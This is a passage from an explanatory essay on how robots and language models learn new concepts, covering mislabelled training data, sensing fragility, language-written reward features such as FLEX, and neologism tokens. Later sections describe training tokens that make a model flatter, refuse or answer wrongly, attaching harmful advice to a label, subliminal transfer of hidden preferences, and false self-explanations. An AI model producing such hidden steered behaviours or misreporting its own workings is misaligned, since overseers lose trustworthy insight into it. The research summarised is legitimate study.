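In simulation, for most concepts, a little over half of the positions found this way satisfied the true concept. That is much better than the directly trained networks, some of which barely passed 10%, but well below the 80% accuracy on ready-made scenes. The accuracy is probably lower here because the search looks for the highest score anywhere, so it tends to find positions that φ_h wrongly scores highly.

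### How a mistake spreads to 80,000 labels

Suppose a person uses this method to teach personal space, and wants mugs to stay at least 30 cm from their face. By chance, none of the labelled scenes has a distance between 28 and 44 cm. The small network places its boundary in that gap, at 36 cm. If the distances in the 80,000 scenes are spread evenly from 0 to 100 cm, φ_l mislabels 6% of them, or 4,800 scenes. All of these errors are between 30 and 36 cm, so φ_h also learns a limit of 36 cm.

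If the same 4,800 errors were scattered at random, 94% of the labels at any distance would still be correct, and φ_h could learn the 30 cm limit. Generating more scenes helps with scattered errors, but here it would only make φ_h reproduce the wrong limit more exactly. Testing φ_h on more machine-labelled scenes would not reveal the problem, because those labels contain the same mistake. To reveal it, the person would have to label some new scenes near the boundary.

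A wrong answer to a feature query can do similar harm. If the person says that size doesn't matter for "near", the program deletes the bounding boxes and φ_l can use only the distance between centres. An 80 cm tray that touches the can has its centre 40 cm away, so φ_l would label it far. The point cloud shows the two objects touching, but the labels train φ_h to ignore that.

If the short list omits each object's material, a person who labels wine glasses as fragile and saucepans as sturdy may only teach φ_l to pick out tall, narrow bounding boxes, and it would then label thousands of pepper mills as fragile.

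### Glass or clear plastic

Even with perfect labels, φ_h can only learn what the camera shows. A glass tumbler and a clear plastic one of the same shape give the same point cloud, but only the glass one is fragile. If 70% of the tumblers in the simulator are glass, the training error is smallest when φ_h gives every tumbler the value 0.7. That value doesn't indicate whether the tumbler in front of the arm is glass.

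Colour photographs contain more clues, such as reflections and the setting. In *Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Gao, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers say which of two photographed household objects was more fragile. An early vision-language model's answers matched theirs on 78.4% of test pairs, and further training on such comparisons raised this to 94.6%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 64.9%. But the workers had also seen only photographs, so the model learned what looks fragile to people, and both could mistake a convincing plastic wine glass for a fragile one.

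A pretrained model's knowledge of objects is still a useful starting point. *Tactile-VLA*, a 2025 robot project, uses it to help set the grip force, gripping light, fragile things gently. After learning suitable forces for some objects, the robot was also better than the alternatives at grasping unfamiliar fragile ones without damage.

The arm could tell the two tumblers apart by lifting them. Glass has a density of about 2.5 g/cm³ and acrylic about 1.2 g/cm³, so a tumbler made of 100 cm³ of material weighs about 250 g in glass and 120 g in acrylic. Weight distinguishes them only if the volume of material is known, since an acrylic tumbler with walls twice as thick weighs about 240 g. A single photograph doesn't even give the overall size. *Accelerating Physical Property Reasoning for Augmented Visual Cognition* (2025) points out that a model may confuse a toy car with a real one and get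 the weight wrong by orders of magnitude.

Squeezing is less informative here because both tumblers are rigid. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, readings from a pressure-sensing glove helped most with properties such as how far a ball was inflated. For pairs of materials hidden under the hand, adding the readings lowered a trained model's accuracy from 87.5% to 45.8%, although there were only 24 pairs. The readings also helped more with comparisons than with judgements about a single object. A force reading can show which of two balls is firmer without showing whether either counts as firm. An arm might therefore do better with a known glass tumbler for comparison.

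Tapping is more promising. In *SonicSense*, Liu and Chen (2024) put contact microphones in the fingertips of a robot hand that cost about $215 to build. The hand tapped objects made of nine materials, including glass and plastic. On objects outside the training data, the material predictions reached an F1 score of 0.52, where 1 means no missed or false identifications. Correcting isolated predictions that disagreed with those for nearby spots raised the score to 0.76. The objects were fixed to a table, so a kitchen arm would have to hold the tumbler steady while tapping it.

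Adding a sensor doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. *Touch-R1* (2026) reports that when sight and touch conflict, general models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro tend to rely on the object's appearance. In one example, an object looks like plastic in a photograph but gives way under pressure like rubber. A model trained to reason about touch identified it as rubber.

Sometimes the arm can handle a tumbler safely without identifying its material. *Learning Gentle Grasping Using Vision, Sound, and Touch* (2025) describes a robot hand that predicts whether a grasp will be both stable and gentle, using sound to measure gentleness during training. It achieved such grasps at a 17% higher rate than a version that used only vision. If gentle handling adds only a few seconds, the arm can treat every clear tumbler as glass. It needs more information before doing something that only plastic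 would survive, such as stacking a heavy pan on top. The arm can carefully lift the tumbler to read any label on the base, which may identify the material.

Only the owner knows certain other facts. The arm cannot tell from measurements that a mug belonged to someone's grandmother, and it may not detect that the handle has been glued back on. It has to ask the owner, and then recognise the same mug next time.

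### Teaching a vision-language model from a few examples

Current models already recognise most household objects, so a few examples may be enough for them to apply that ability to something new. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that do this without changing the network's weights. It also notes that the scene may still reveal little about how an unfamiliar material will respond.

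In *What Makes a Gavagai?*, Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026) tested how well models learn a new visual concept from one positive example and a few negative ones. Their artificial images show creatures that each have a shape, a texture and a pattern. A single positive example fits seven concepts: each attribute alone, each pair, and all three together. The negative examples are meant to show which attributes count, and the model then classifies new images.

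The researchers averaged the accuracy on positive and negative images, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.904 and GPT-6.1 Terra 0.886, while the best of the open-weight models tested scored 0.671. A simpler method that compared images by overall similarity scored about 0.61. These scores come from a version in which the researchers told the models in the prompt that a single attribute defined the concept and that it was a shape, a texture or a pattern. Even the two strongest models benefited substantially from this hint. Many of the weaker models failed even when the researchers gave them the correct attributes of every image in words, so better image recognition alone would not have helped them.

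For an everyday concept, the model mainly has to learn which borderline cases a particular person would include. In *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) had nine people each spend two 90-minute sessions teaching Gemini 2.5 concepts such as "healthy food". Their system shows the person borderline images, such as a salad with a creamy sauce. The person says whether each one fits the concept, and the system revises a written definition to match.

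For one group, the model started with an F1 score of 0.48 on healthy food. It found 99% of the images that these people considered healthy, but they agreed with only a third of the images it picked. After about 45 minutes of teaching, 44% of its picks were right, though it found only 84% of the healthy images, and the F1 score rose to 0.58. Letting a language model elaborate the definition without asking the person raised the score only to 0.50. In another group, which searched for borderline images and edited the definition by hand, the untaught model already scored 0.82, and teaching did not improve it. The same model with the same short description worked nearly well enough for some people and was quite wrong for others. Newer models may follow a definition more closely, but each person still has to supply their own.

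An individual object is easier to teach than a property. In *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, Lee, Mo and Han (2025) give a robot about five photographs of someone's cup. A separate program finds the best match in the scene, tints it red in the camera image and changes "my cup" to "the red cup" in the instruction. The robot's own model stays the same. With this method, a real robot arm's success rate rose from 30% (about chance) to 80% at selecting the right object from three similar ones, and from 18.8% to 58.8% at picking the object up and putting it somewhere.

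The researchers also tried training a new token to stand for the object. The model then identified the object in pictures more than 95% of the time, but the arm completed fewer than a third of the pick-and-place tasks. Tinting the image worked better because the robot's model had already learned to act on colours.

Five photographs of a glued mug would let the arm recognise that mug among similar ones and apply what the owner said about it. But the arm won't learn from them what "fragile" means, because they are equally good examples of "blue", "has a handle" and "belongs to this person".

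## Describing a concept in words

If photographs of the glued mug are ambiguous, its owner can clarify the concept by typing the word "fragile". A language model can then work out which property the word refers to and write a short program that computes it from the robot's data. That program becomes the missing feature. The owner doesn't have to label scenes or guide the robot's arm by hand, because the language model already has some version of the concept from its training text.

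The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Eureka, a 2024 system in which a language model writes an entire reward function and revises it after reading a summary of the training. In several later robot methods, a language model writes only the reward function's features, and their weights are learned from demonstrations.

### A feature in a few lines of code

FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, gives the language model an example function to imitate. The function looks up every object with a given property, such as "book". For each step of the path, it then computes this number for each of those objects:

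max(0.4 − d, 0)

Here d is the horizontal distance in metres between the gripper and the object. The function adds up the values from each step of the path and averages the totals over the objects. For a path with one step 10 cm from a laptop and another 30 cm away, the total is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. A path that never comes within 40 cm of an object scores 0.

Anyone who reads Python can see what this feature measures, which is not true of a trained network. They can also see assumptions that the person never made. The 40 cm limit comes from the researchers' example, and demonstrations can change the weight on the feature but not the limit. Like the formula for personal space in the feature-trace experiments, the function ignores height. Because the function averages over devices, a step 10 cm from a laptop and far from a phone scores 0.15, but it would score 0.3 if the laptop were the only device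 on the table. With the same weight, the arm would be half as cautious around the laptop when the phone is there.

### Adding, generalising and masking

Suppose the arm is carrying coffee and has features for the distance to its goal and to a wooden bowl. The person types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX can make three kinds of edit in response: adding a feature for the laptop, generalising it to all electronics, and masking the feature for the bowl so that the reward ignores it.

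Before adding a feature, the language model checks whether the existing ones are enough. It receives the task, the earlier corrections, the new correction and the current list of features. If the list already covers every object and relationship that the correction mentions or implies, the model must answer that no new feature is needed. Otherwise it may propose one. The prompt includes a warning against proposing a feature just because an object is in the scene.

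To generalise, the model first states the purpose of the correction in at most two sentences, for example that coffee would damage the laptop. Then it decides whether each feature serves that purpose. If a feature does, the model may replace the object in its name with a broader property, so that "distance to laptop" becomes "distance to electronics". When a correction concerns a new object, the program has to add a feature for that object before the model can generalise it.

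To mask features, the model answers 1 or 0 for each one, depending on whether the reward needs it. The researchers ask about one feature at a time because this gave more consistent answers than asking for the whole list at once. The program then learns the weights of the remaining features from demonstrations.

The model may generalise only to properties that someone has already listed for the objects. In the researchers' example, the laptop is listed as rectangular, metal and electronic, and the phone as lightweight, metal and electronic, so "metal" and "electronic" each cover both devices. A program that learned only from paths would need a scene with a metal tray to tell these two properties apart. The language model can rule out "metal" from the word "spill", because spilled coffee would ruin a phone but not a metal tray.

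### Isolating each edit

The researchers first tested FLEX in a simulated grid where a robot had to reach a goal. In one set of scenarios, the correction was always "Don't burn yourself on the stove", but the robot started with different features, so it needed different edits. For comparison, one method listed every feature it could think of and then masked the irrelevant ones. Another rewrote the whole list after each correction, without separate instructions for the three edits. The scores show how good the resulting paths were, from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best:

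| Edits needed | FLEX | List everything, then mask | Rewrite the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| generalise | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| mask | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| add and mask | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| mask and generalise | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| all three | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

ALGAE, an earlier method that can only add features, did well when adding was enough, but scored between 0.59 and 0.77 when the robot needed more than one kind of edit. Rewriting the list gave erratic results, even with the same language model. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from breaking the job into narrow questions.

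FLEX used GPT-4o. In 105 separate trials of each edit, the model made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time when adding, 5.7% when generalising and 3.8% when masking. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one. The scores are higher than that would suggest, probably because some mistakes are harmless, such as adding a superfluous feature when the weight learned for it from the demonstrations is near zero. GPT-4o was already an old model in 2026, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes.

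### Five corrections in a row

The next tests used a simulated Franka arm on three tasks: keeping coffee away from electronics, a lit candle away from flammable things, and a bowling ball away from fragile things (a wine glass and a ceramic plate). Each task had five stages with different objects on the table, and the features from one stage carried over to the next.

In the coffee task, the person at first sees only a bowl, wrongly thinks it matters, and types "Go near the bowl," so the program adds a feature for it. At the second stage there is also a laptop, and the program adds another feature when the person types "Don't spill on my laptop." Then the bowl overlaps with the laptop, so the first feature pulls the coffee towards the laptop until the person types "Wait, ignore the bowl now."

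At the fourth stage, a phone overlaps with the laptop. The arm avoids both, because a path that stays clear of one also stays clear of the other. The person types "Good, don't spill on my laptop." FLEX changes nothing, since the list already has a feature for the laptop and nobody mentioned the phone. When the laptop is gone at the fifth stage, no feature in the list makes the arm avoid the phone. The program generalises the laptop feature to electronics only after the person types "Don't spill on my phone too."

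Across the three tasks, FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well at later stages. The other methods needed more corrections and got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

Twelve people then typed their own corrections, using FLEX, ALGAE and the method that lists everything, each method on a different task. At every stage they watched the arm's current path and the correct one, and described what should change. They rated FLEX higher than ALGAE for task performance (p = 0.035), for understanding what they meant (p = 0.006) and for leaving other behaviour alone (p = 0.047). They also rated it higher than the method that lists everything for understanding (p = 0.031). The differences in ease of use were not significant.

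Participants watched a simulation because some of the competing methods made the arm move erratically. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence. However, the researchers had chosen all three preferences in advance, and most people share them. The study shows that FLEX can interpret ordinary people's imprecise wording, but not whether it can learn a preference that only one person holds.

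### What language and demonstrations contribute

*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (ALGAE; Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses demonstrations to detect that a concept is missing and a language model to supply it, so the person doesn't need to give a spoken correction. The program first learns the best reward it can with its current features and uses it to plan a path. The language model compares this path with the person's demonstration, names one feature that could explain the difference, and writes code for it. The program then learns new weights from the demonstrations, and the cycle repeats until the planned path resembles the demonstration.

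The researchers tried this with a simulated arm that carried a mug, and measured path quality on the same scale from 0 to 1. When the missing feature was distance to a laptop, ALGAE scored 0.90 with new goals. A network trained directly on the robot's raw data scored 0.40, and a language model that wrote the whole reward without demonstrations scored 0.63. For distance to a person, ALGAE did no better than the language model alone. It scored 0.66 with new goals and 0.53 when the person had moved, and the language model scored 0.67 and 0.53. Peng and colleagues also used the true features, which a real robot would not have, to decide when to stop adding new features. They suggest that a person could decide this instead.

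In *Masked IRL*, by contrast, the language model doesn't write any code. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, describe the scene with 19 numbers for the positions and orientations of the gripper, a person, a laptop and a table. From an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", the model marks each number as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0). A network learns the reward r from demonstrations, with an extra error for reacting to irrelevant numbers:

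L_mask = Σ (1 − m_j) |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|

The sum runs over all the numbers j and all the states s in the demonstrations. Suppose the instruction concerns only the laptop, and the program shifts the person's position by a random amount. If the reward changes from −1.4 to −1.1, the error is 0.3. Training reduces the error until moving the person hardly affects the reward. Language thus limits what the demonstrations could mean, and the demonstrations determine the reward within those limits.

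On average, a network that received the instruction without this extra error needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. Simply deleting the irrelevant numbers worked with perfect marks but poorly with the language model's marks, because the network could not recover a number that the model had wrongly marked as irrelevant. The method can't supply a missing concept such as fragility, though, because none of the 19 numbers contains information about it for the model to mark.

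Hwang and colleagues also addressed vague instructions. When the person says only "Stay away", a second language model, GPT-5, compares the demonstration with the shortest path and suggests what the person wanted to avoid. It found the correct meaning 76.4% of the time. For training, the researchers used the most accurate of five rounds of suggestions. A robot could not have identified that round without access to the correct answers.

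*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) starts with a reward that a robot has already learned and extends it to new objects. A language model compares a person's demonstrations with ordinary paths and puts the likely purpose into words, such as "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics". When the robot meets new objects, the model matches each one to a known object with the same role or labels it irrelevant. For example, it might treat a tablet as a laptop. The robot then applies its old reward unchanged.

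In simulated tests with more than 50 new objects, this method was better at predicting which of two paths the person preferred than matching objects by appearance or by the similarity of their descriptions. It also outperformed a language model that had not been told the purpose. It beat the next best method by 20% in the two harder tasks, packing a backpack and putting things in a drawer, and by 7% in the two easier ones. Matching by appearance or description paired a paintbrush with a broomstick or a toothbrush, whereas knowing that the person was packing art supplies led this method to pair it with modelling clay. But the method treats a matched object exactly like the original, so an egg matched to a wine glass is gripped like a wine glass.

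### Two programs for "fragile"

Suppose the person tells the arm "be careful with fragile things", and a language model decides that "careful" means gripping lightly. It could write this feature, where a higher number means more danger to the object:

```
danger(object, grip_force):
    glass_objects = objects in the scene listed as "glass"
    if object is in glass_objects:
        return grip_force
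    return 0
```

Or it could estimate the force that would break the object:

```
danger(object, grip_force):
    breaking_force = strength of material
                     × height × wall² / width
    return grip_force / breaking_force
```

The second formula is roughly right for a thin-walled cylinder squeezed from two sides. A result above 1 means that the object should break. With a grip of 20 newtons, lengths in millimetres and rough values for strength in newtons per square millimetre, the two programs give these results:

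| Object | Breaking force in newtons | Glass list | Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| wine glass | 40 × 80 × 1² / 80 = 40 | 20 | 0.50 |
| thick glass casserole dish | 40 × 75 × 6² / 250 = 432 | 20 | 0.05 |
| stoneware mug | 40 × 90 × 4² / 80 = 720 | 0 | 0.03 |
| the same mug with a glued handle | 720 | 0 | 0.03 |
| egg | 20 × 60 × 0.35² / 45 = 3.3 | 0 | 6.1 |

The programs give the same result for the wine glass and the mug. If the person demonstrates with only these two objects, both programs fit the demonstrations and the arm might use either. The programs give different results for the casserole dish and the egg. With the glass list, the arm would hold the heavy dish as lightly as the wine glass and might drop it, and it would squeeze the egg without limiting its force.

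The force estimate also has problems. A camera rarely shows how thick a wall is, and because the formula squares the thickness, overestimating it by a factor of two makes the object seem four times as strong. The formula also ignores the egg's domed shape, which lets a real egg withstand roughly ten times the calculated force. This error is harmless because the arm should grip an egg lightly either way. However, both programs treat the glued mug as sturdy because neither receives information about the repair. Neither would help with the bowling ball, where being careful means keeping a heavy object away from fragile ones.

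Automatic code checks would not reveal any of this. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes basic tests of whether generated code runs and returns output of the right shape and type, and both programs would pass them. A person can easily spot the word "glass" in the first program, but only by reading the code and not just its name, "danger".

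### The reason behind a correction, and whose reason it is

Researchers who favour this approach argue that words convey the reason for a correction, so a person needs to give far fewer examples. The word "spill", for instance, identifies liquid damage as the concern, whereas a demonstration would show only that a robot arm moved away from a laptop.

An experiment with human teachers and learners supports part of this argument. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, had learners steer a character around a screen to collect objects whose value depended on colour and shape. Their teachers could see the values and either sent messages or demonstrated by playing the level themselves. When teachers could also see the colours and shapes, the two kinds of teaching led to similar scores, 100 with messages and 98 with demonstrations. But only learners who received messages properly learned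 that pink circles were especially valuable. Those who watched demonstrations were more likely to learn the simpler rule that circles are good.

When teachers could see the values but not the colours and shapes, demonstrations still worked, with an average score of 105. With messages, the average fell to 59, the same as for people who had no teacher. A robot arm and its owner can be in a similar situation, for example when the owner talks about fragility but the arm's data contain only positions. With simulated learners in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), demonstrations worked better for easy tasks, while language worked better for harder ones and when there was little data.

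A remaining objection is that the language model supplies an average speaker's concept. Someone with limited reach may want the robot arm to bring a mug right up to their mouth, but a model that assumes the usual reason will have the arm keep hot drinks away from faces. Such differences are common even when everyone uses the same words, as people's own rules about sharp utensils showed. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that its method handles widely held preferences easily but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones.

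Generalising can also go too far. If the arm extends "Don't spill on my laptop" to everything electronic, and the list of properties describes the coffee machine as electronic, the arm will tend to avoid holding a mug under it. The instruction alone doesn't determine how far to generalise. In three of the seven grid scenarios, the robot started with the same features and received the same warning about the stove, but the researchers wanted it to avoid all heat sources in two of them and only the stove in the third. Amin and colleagues similarly report that their language model varies unpredictably in how broadly it describes a person's purpose.

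Text-only models have the same difficulty. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (*RLVF*, 2024) found that a model given feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" tended to apply it in other situations too. They had GPT-4 write prompts where the feedback applied and similar ones where it did not, then trained the model to change its behaviour only on the first kind. This reduced the overgeneralisation by 30%, and the model followed the feedback about as well as before. But the boundary between the two kinds of prompt again depended on GPT-4's guess about what the person meant.

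The robot could instead ask the person. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model that infers a person's hidden preference from how their behaviour changes, and can question them when it is unsure. In the laptop example, the robot could ask "Should I avoid the coffee machine as well?", which would take a few seconds to answer. This is better than asking "Should I avoid electronics?", because the person might say yes without thinking of the coffee machine. Similarly, if the robot asks whether its arm should be careful with fragile things, the person will say yes even if the robot's program for "fragile" is only a list of glass objects.

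## Teaching a language model a new word

When a person and a language model both use the word "fragile", the person has little reason to check that the model uses it in the same way. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim of Google DeepMind proposed new words partly for this reason in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (February 2025). They argue that a familiar label leads people to assume that a machine has the familiar concept. For example, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". A new label, such as sentiment_M for "machine sentiment", would remind people that the machine's version probably differs from theirs in ways nobody has worked out yet.

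A word also saves repeating a long description. Someone who wants special care for glasses that can be held safely but break if put down hard could call them "~softland". They could then ask for "the ~softland glasses last" or "nothing ~softland on the top shelf" instead of describing the glasses in every request.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that machines will develop more concepts that people lack as they overtake people at more tasks, contrary to the objection that larger models will end up with human concepts anyway. Kim had already worked with other researchers to extract such concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and teach them to four top grandmasters. The three also accept critics' point that ordinary language can describe anything, if at length, but note how hard it would be to talk about houses, let alone houseboats, without the word "house". This reply concedes a lot, because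 if a long description works as well as the new word, the new word mainly saves typing. A new word would help most when nobody can find the right description, since researchers can train it from examples without first putting the concept into English.

### Training one embedding

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token in its vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token at the input of the network. In Mistral 7B, an open model, the list has 4,096 numbers. To add a word, researchers add one token to the vocabulary, start it with a copy of the embedding of an unrelated word such as "single", and adjust only the new token's embedding. The rest of the model stays unchanged, so it behaves as before when the new word is absent from the prompt.

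In October 2025, the same three researchers and a fourth tested this on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord et al., 2025). For each concept, they took 700 varied questions and added a request such as "Give me a ~flattery answer". The model receives the new word as a single token without letters, so the spelling only helps people. For flattery, a stronger model wrote three flattering answers to each question, which gave 2,100 training instances. Each instance paired a flattering answer, marked as preferred, with an ordinary answer, marked as rejected, and included no explanation of what the word meant.

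Training should make the preferred answers more likely than the rejected ones. Let c be the change in the logarithm of the preferred answer's probability since training began, and r the same change for the rejected answer. The error is:

L = −ln σ(β(c − r)) − ln σ(βc)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, and β controls how quickly that probability approaches 0 or 1. The first term is the Bradley–Terry rule applied to the two answers, with βc and βr as their values. The second term is large if the preferred answer has become less likely than it was at the start.

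Suppose β is 0.2. Before training, c and r are both 0 and the error is 1.39. If training raises c to 10 and lowers r to −5, the error falls to 0.18. If c instead falls to −5 and r to −20, the difference between them is still 15, so the first term is just as small, but the second raises the error to 1.36. Without the second term, training could reduce the error by making both answers unlikely, and the model might then write something else entirely.

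### What the new words changed

Hewitt and colleagues tested each word on 100 new questions. A language model scored the answers out of 10, and the researchers measured how much of the gap between Gemma's ordinary answers and the training answers the word closed. A result of 0% means no change, and 100% means the new answers matched the training answers on average.

| Intended effect | Ordinary answers | Training answers | Gap closed |
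|---|---|---|---|
| long answers | 778 words | 1,512 words | 36% |
| short answers | 787 words | 90 words | 105% |
| one-sentence answers | 42.9 sentences | 1.2 sentences | 98% |
| frequent use of "like" | 0.3% of words | 9.0% of words | 103% |
| flattery | 1.6 out of 10 | 8.5 out of 10 | 103% |
| refusals | 1.3 out of 10 | 9.1 out of 10 | 95% |
| wrong answers | 1.3 out of 10 | 7.6 out of 10 | 103% |

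The average was 92%, or 101% without the long answers. The word for long answers increased their length only to about 1,040 words. A detailed English request for exhaustive answers did hardly better, at 39%, so the limit may come from Gemma rather than the new word. The average fell to 70% with a simpler error that only rewards a high probability for the preferred answers.

The researchers then tried five narrower concepts from AxBench, a collection of tests for steering language models. For one concept, references to islands, an answer about getting promoted might describe being surrounded by water with no way to reach the mainland. The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines use of the concept, fluency and following the original instruction. Four of the five new words scored between 1.78 and 1.91, about the same as their training answers. The word for payments and salaries scored 1.54, compared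 with 1.72 for its training answers, mainly because Gemma followed the original instructions less well.

Putting examples in the prompt worked less well for Gemma than training a new word. On five of the simple concepts, ten training examples in the prompt closed 46% of the gap, while the trained words closed about 100%. The comparison is uneven because the words were trained on 2,100 instances. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a more capable model, closed 96% of the gap with the same ten examples, so someone with a strong model may not need to train a word.

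### Using several new words together

New words should also work in combination, as ordinary words do. When Hewitt and colleagues asked for two concepts at once, words trained with a single fixed request closed 52% of the gap on average. Training with many differently phrased requests, including some with "not", raised this to 76%. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) instead trains a separate token for "and", after first training and freezing a token for each behaviour. The "and" token starts from zero so that it doesn't favour any one behaviour.

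Hewitt and colleagues also trained three words jointly: one for short answers, one for answers with more numbers, and one, ~likely, for answers that Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference answer. When asked for ~likely answers, Gemma produced them 67% of the time with the new words and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt instead. On requests for all three properties, the new words scored 0.48 and the examples 0.39. But the examples worked better for short answers alone, succeeding 92% of the time, compared with 74% for the new words.

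Shortness may have become a proxy for ~likely. When Gemma was asked for ~likely alone, 63% of its answers were also short. When it was asked for numbers as well, only 4% were short, and the success rate for ~likely fell to 24%. The researchers take the 4% as evidence that Gemma was not simply shortening its answers. But the fall in success suggests that its earlier success depended largely on shortness, unless numbers make an answer less probable for some other reason.

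### Asking the model what the word means

Since the new word can appear in any sentence, people can ask the model to define it. Hewitt and colleagues call the result a self-verbalisation. They asked Gemma twelve questions about each word, such as what ~wrong responses are like, and had Gemini-2.5-Flash condense the answers into one instruction. They then replaced the new word in the prompt with this instruction and measured the behaviour again, which they call a plug-in evaluation. The instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, while the best single-word synonym for each concept closed only 39% on average.

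An inaccurate description can still get a high score. The description of ~wrong closed 127% of the gap, more than the word itself. But the training answers for ~wrong were meant to be factually wrong or fatally flawed, while Gemma's description was an instruction to reply with random words, strings of characters or unfinished sentences. Gibberish also counts as a wrong answer, so the score did not distinguish it from the kind of answer used in training.

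The score can also be high because Gemini imitates Gemma's replies. Gemma's replies about the word for frequent "like" were themselves full of "like", and the researchers suspect that Gemini copied this habit rather than following anything Gemma said about the word. Gemma's synonyms for the word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", which had almost no effect on how often "like" appeared. They are synonyms of "single", the word whose embedding the researchers had used as the starting point. For the word for short answers, the starting point was "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms included "exact" and "precise". Some of the synonyms therefore seem to describe the word that training started from rather than what the new word does after training.

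### "Give me a lack answer"

In an informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word they had trained to produce one-sentence answers. Gemma made up an etymology, saying the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and listed "no", "lack" and "absence" among the synonyms. They then added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, and the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length of answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been given the new word, from 37 sentences to 4.

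The paper calls "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that seems unrelated to people but has a similar effect on a model. Asking Gemma for "a record answer" left its average response at 42.8 sentences, so not every odd request has this effect. But "lack" may not be entirely machine-only, since it implies that something is missing. Both models also come from Google, so they may share habits that other companies' models don't have.

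Gemma's explanation of the word was false, but one of the synonyms that came with it worked. A model can also use a word correctly but define it badly. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained three larger models on a new word for reckless advice about extreme sports. They wanted harmful behaviour to attach to this label during later training, so that they could then delete it. Their training included requests for a certain kind of answer, as well as questions about whether an answer contained the concept and which of two answers had more of it. The models answered these questions about new examples with at least 93% accuracy.

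Africa and Holmes then asked each model 90 times what the word meant. Qwen's most frequent reply was "imbalance", though it also gave "risky", "careless" and "negligence". Gemma's most frequent replies were "understand", "lied" and "succeed", and OLMo's were "entity" and "object". Gemma and OLMo could recognise reckless advice by the new word, but neither gave a definition related to recklessness.

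How a model is taught the word determines which of these abilities it gains. In pilot tests on smaller models, Africa and Holmes trained words only with requests like those of Hewitt and colleagues ("Give me a ... answer"). In 11 of 12 tests, these words failed the required standard for recognising the concept and comparing examples of it. So a word that makes a model flatter people may be little use for asking it whether someone else's letter is flattering. By contrast, with the trained token for a person's cup, the model could identify the cup, but the robot arm often failed to fetch it.

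It is better to treat a model's definition of a new word as a guess to test. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) test descriptions as they search for one. In their main experiment, a model instructed to love a certain animal continued sequences of numbers, and the researchers kept only the numbers. They trained 128 input vectors, much like the embeddings of new words, to make the same model predict these numbers. Then they asked the model to write out the vectors as text, one sentence at a time. After each sentence, they replaced the vectors with the text so far and kept the versions that helped the model predict the numbers best.

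Of the 20 descriptions, 18 named the right animal. When given these descriptions as instructions, the model stated the corresponding preference 88% of the time, compared with 4% without any. This is impressive for data that appear to contain only numbers, but the hidden cause was itself an English instruction, so a good English description was certain to exist. In a later experiment on excessive agreement with the user, one description included an irrelevant remark about carbohydrates. Hu and colleagues warn that descriptions can contain such invented details and that nobody yet understands well why models can describe trained vectors at all.

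### Teaching a concept or pointing to one

With every other weight frozen, the network computes the same function of its inputs as before, and training only finds a new input. It is still unknown whether this input refers to something the network had already learned or can combine the network's parts into an ability the network lacked.

Most of the concepts researchers have tried to teach were clearly already in the model. For AxBench, Gemma itself wrote the training answers after receiving the concept in plain English. The new word for islands taught it to respond to that word as it already responded to the English description. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, directly compared new words with English instructions. They taught Mistral 7B one word for answers of under 50 words and another for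 answers suited to young schoolchildren. They also gave the unchanged model the English instructions that had produced the training answers, and fine-tuned separate copies on the same answers.

| Method | Mean length in words | Gap closed | Child-friendliness out of 10 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary answers | 303.1 | 0% | 3.0 | 0% |
| English instruction | 54.7 | 94.8% | 6.9 | 85.7% |
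| new word | 53.0 | 95.5% | 6.1 | 69.2% |
| both new words | 81.7 | 84.5% | 4.1 | 23.4% |
| fine-tuning | 346.3 | −16.5% | 5.7 | 60.3% |

The English instruction worked as well as the new word for producing short answers and better for producing child-friendly ones. Mistral therefore already had both concepts, and the new words referred to them.

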